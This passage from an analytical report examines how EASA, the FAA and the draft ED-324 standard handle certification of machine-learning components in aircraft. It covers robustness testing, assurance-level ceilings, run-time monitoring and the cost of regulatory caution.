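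EASA also asks developers to explain the model's outputs well enough that engineers can investigate errors and pilots can tell when to rely on those outputs. If nobody can fully explain a network, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

### Robustness and chosen inputs

EASA's main guidance on machine learning, its concept paper of March 2024, lists "ensuring robustness and absence of 'unintended behaviour'" as one of the challenges. Robustness includes acceptable behaviour in adverse conditions and resistance to what Bezzecchi and colleagues call "small input perturbations or noise".

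Those phrases cover adversarial examples only if the tester searches for the worst perturbation. A deliberately chosen perturbation can do far more harm than random noise of the same size, so a manufacturer could show that its detector tolerates noise without learning much about how it performs under attack. A useful requirement would also state a threat model and a perturbation budget, and the tester would need to use an attack designed for that detector.

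The 2024 concept paper puts information security in a separate chapter from learning assurance, with its own graded objectives. This division makes sense within a company, where different specialists do the work, but an altered camera image concerns both groups. The safety engineers may regard it as sabotage, which conventional safety assessments exclude, while the security engineers may protect the data link without addressing the model's weakness to altered inputs. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect "data drift, cyber threats, misuse" and unexpected behaviour after deployment. This question covers both safety and security but doesn't set a sufficient level of robustness.

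### From guidance to rules

EASA classifies applications by the role people play in them. At Level 1, the system assists a person. At Level 2, it shares the work with a person and can take automatic decisions under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

| Document | Status | Levels | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Guidance | 1 and 2 | Mainly supervised learning |
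| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed rules | 1 and 2 | Supervised and unsupervised learning |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft guidance | Adds 3 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |

The concept papers are not law, but until rules exist, EASA can apply their objectives to individual projects through special conditions. It reported in 2023 that it was already doing so.

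EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 would turn learning assurance and the agency's other demands into formal specifications. EASA published it in response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires aviation rules to take account of the Act's demands on high-risk systems. The notice sets out a framework for all of aviation, and a second notice is to connect this framework to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other domains. According to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025), the proposal allows for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

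The proposal had not become a rule by autumn 2026. The consultation was to last three months, according to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025). In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was still moving towards domain-specific requirements, the subject of the second notice.

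Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper goes further than the draft rules. It covers reinforcement learning, which produced most of the X-62A's agents, and symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules and knowledge. It also explores Level 3 operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA took comments until 12 August 2026. Issue 03 is the most relevant of the three documents for a learned flight controller, but it is still a draft of non-binding guidance.

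### The draft industry standard

Regulators usually accept an industry standard as a means of compliance rather than write detailed engineering methods themselves. A manufacturer that follows the standard has met the corresponding rule. EASA and the FAA both accept DO-178C this way. The joint EUROCAE and SAE committee is writing a counterpart for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* describes it as the first international standard of its kind.

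The draft also uses a W-shaped process. It groups one or more models with the software that prepares their inputs and outputs into a single "machine learning constituent". Developers apply learning assurance to the constituent, then use DO-178C for its software and DO-254, a similar guideline, for its electronic hardware. They must also compare the installed model with the trained one at a higher level, because tests of the separate parts can't show that the two models still behave alike.

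The version of the standard that SAE and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 covered only supervised models that developers freeze before use. It applied only up to DAL C, so manufacturers could not use it for functions whose safety assessment called for DAL A or B. It also left out information security and human factors. SAE and EUROCAE said the limits guarded against the uncertainties of a new technology, and they planned a second issue that would cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

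Publication of ED-324 has slipped. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, after which the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on information security had the same target date, and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require was due in June 2027.

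The delay also affects the rules, because EASA was concerned that the standard might not be ready in time to support them. Late standards have affected the wider AI Act too. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that they were part of the reason the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### What the limit means for flight control

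A flight control function whose failure would be catastrophic needs level A. If a network's error could cause the catastrophe by itself, the first issue of ED-324 provides no way to get the network approved. EASA has separately said that it will at first accept only applications whose learned parts are below levels A and B. A manufacturer could still propose its own method, but it would have no agreed standard to follow and little reason to expect approval.

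Of the earlier aircraft examples, NASA's F-15 networks fall outside the draft whatever their level, because they kept learning in flight. The X-62A agents fall outside the first issue if they learned by reinforcement. TaxiNet and the ACAS Xu networks learned from labelled examples and stayed fixed afterwards, so whether they are covered would depend on how much harm a wrong output could do.

Run-time assurance may offer a way around the ceiling. Under the aircraft-level guidelines, ARP 4754, a component can have a lower assurance level than the function it serves if independent parts would also have to fail before the harm occurred. If one of those parts is developed to level A, another can be developed to a level as low as C. A learned controller at level C could then operate with a level A monitor and backup. EASA does not allow a lower level merely because the network is part of a larger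 system, so the manufacturer would have to demonstrate the independence. Demonstrating it is more plausible for a monitor that enforces an altitude floor than for one that checks a runway detector, because the detector's monitor may itself need a learned model.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has started from individual applications instead of a general framework. Under its 2024 roadmap, it keeps existing methods except where they are clearly inadequate and begins with low-risk functions. The roadmap separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. When an applicant proposes something new, the applicant and the FAA agree on the evidence in a document called an issue paper.

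Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins and the FAA classified it as DAL D because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision. Collins described the network's operational design domain, training data and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that set out how such evidence could meet its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that existing processes can handle a neural network, though one of the three works for Collins. The case does show this for harmless advice, but it provides little evidence about functions that can cause an accident.

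The FAA also objects that ED-324 pays too much attention to the development process and too little to the finished model. In meetings with industry, it described the properties for which it would want specific requirements and evidence:

- precision, or how closely the outputs match the right answers in the data;
- behaviour, both inside the operational design domain and outside it;
- expected error in use;
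- a statistical measure of confidence in the output;
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes;
- completeness of the data over all valid inputs.

Adversarial fragility would show up in a model's sensitivity to small input changes, but whether a test detects it depends on how sensitivity is measured. A detector's output might barely move under typical small changes and still change sharply under the worst one, so a fragile model could have low average sensitivity.

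The FAA has not yet published general rules for learned components. A US government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), finds that it is still unclear how to certify them with confidence.

Road vehicles have their own standards. A document from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, lists ISO/PAS 8800:2024, which covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. UL 4600, from 2020, covers the evaluation of autonomous products, and the aviation committee drew on it for ED-324. The larger difference between the two industries is when they gather evidence. Waymo has gathered most of its evidence while operating a public service and recalled its cars when faults appeared, whereas aviation regulators want convincing evidence before passengers fly.

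### The case for caution and its price

The main argument for the ceiling at level C is that nobody has an accepted way to justify a higher one. Networks have little operating history in aircraft. The early ACAS Xu networks satisfied most of the rules that engineers checked, but collisions were still possible. Every aircraft of a type can carry the same weights, so a fault triggered by fog, for example, could affect a whole fleet at once. Starting with advisory functions gives engineers a chance to find such faults while a pilot can still ignore the output. Where conventional software already works well, as in basic flight control, passengers lose little if networks are introduced later.

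The drawback is greater where conventional software can't do the job. EASA acknowledges that some applications could improve safety in ways that conventional methods would not. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention finding casualties in difficult conditions and detecting unforeseen obstacles, but do not estimate how many accidents this would prevent.

A strict limit could keep a system that reduces accidents out of use. Suppose helicopters of one type hit wires once in a million flight hours. A learned system that steers away from wires would prevent half of these accidents but cause a new one every ten million hours. Over ten million hours, the number of accidents would fall from ten to six. Yet the system would cause accidents at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 times the limit of 10⁻⁹, so a regulator applying that limit would reject it.

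But the regulator would not know these numbers in advance. To show that the system prevents more accidents than it causes, its maker would need about six million flight hours in which the system caused none, by the rule of three. A thousand helicopters flying 500 hours a year would take 12 years to reach that total. The maker could begin sooner by installing the system as an adviser and recording what it would have done. The draft standard's ceiling allows this if the safety assessment puts the adviser at level C or below. The benefit lost through this caution is therefore greatest where the pilot has no time to react, and smallest where advice alone would achieve most of what the system can do.

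Some of the delay comes from differences between regulators rather than from caution. If EASA and the FAA ask for different evidence, a manufacturer has to certify the same network twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the extra cost would probably keep the technology out of aircraft, and they recommend joint pilot projects and mutual recognition of approvals. As manufacturers' engineers, they would gain from these changes, but removing duplicated paperwork wouldn't make a network less safe.

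### Process evidence and measured reliability

A strong experiment by D'Amour and colleagues supports the FAA's objection to ED-324. They trained 50 copies of one image classifier with the same data and code, yet some handled pixelated images much better than others. An auditor who examined only the training process could not have told the copies apart. Good records of data and training can expose many mistakes, but they cannot show whether the copy installed in an aircraft is one of the more robust ones.

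SAE and EUROCAE reply that their approach is based on performance because developers must also verify the trained model against its requirements. This answers part of the objection, but the result still depends on the test data.

At level C, regulators could ask for both process evidence and measured failure rates. The limit for a major failure condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and a hundred systems running continuously for about four months without such a failure could support that figure. For many functions, this would be practicable if the systems first ran in an advisory role in their intended operating conditions. The test would have to be repeated, at least in part, whenever the manufacturer retrained the network. At level A, no feasible test is long enough, so measurement cannot make up for gaps in the process evidence.
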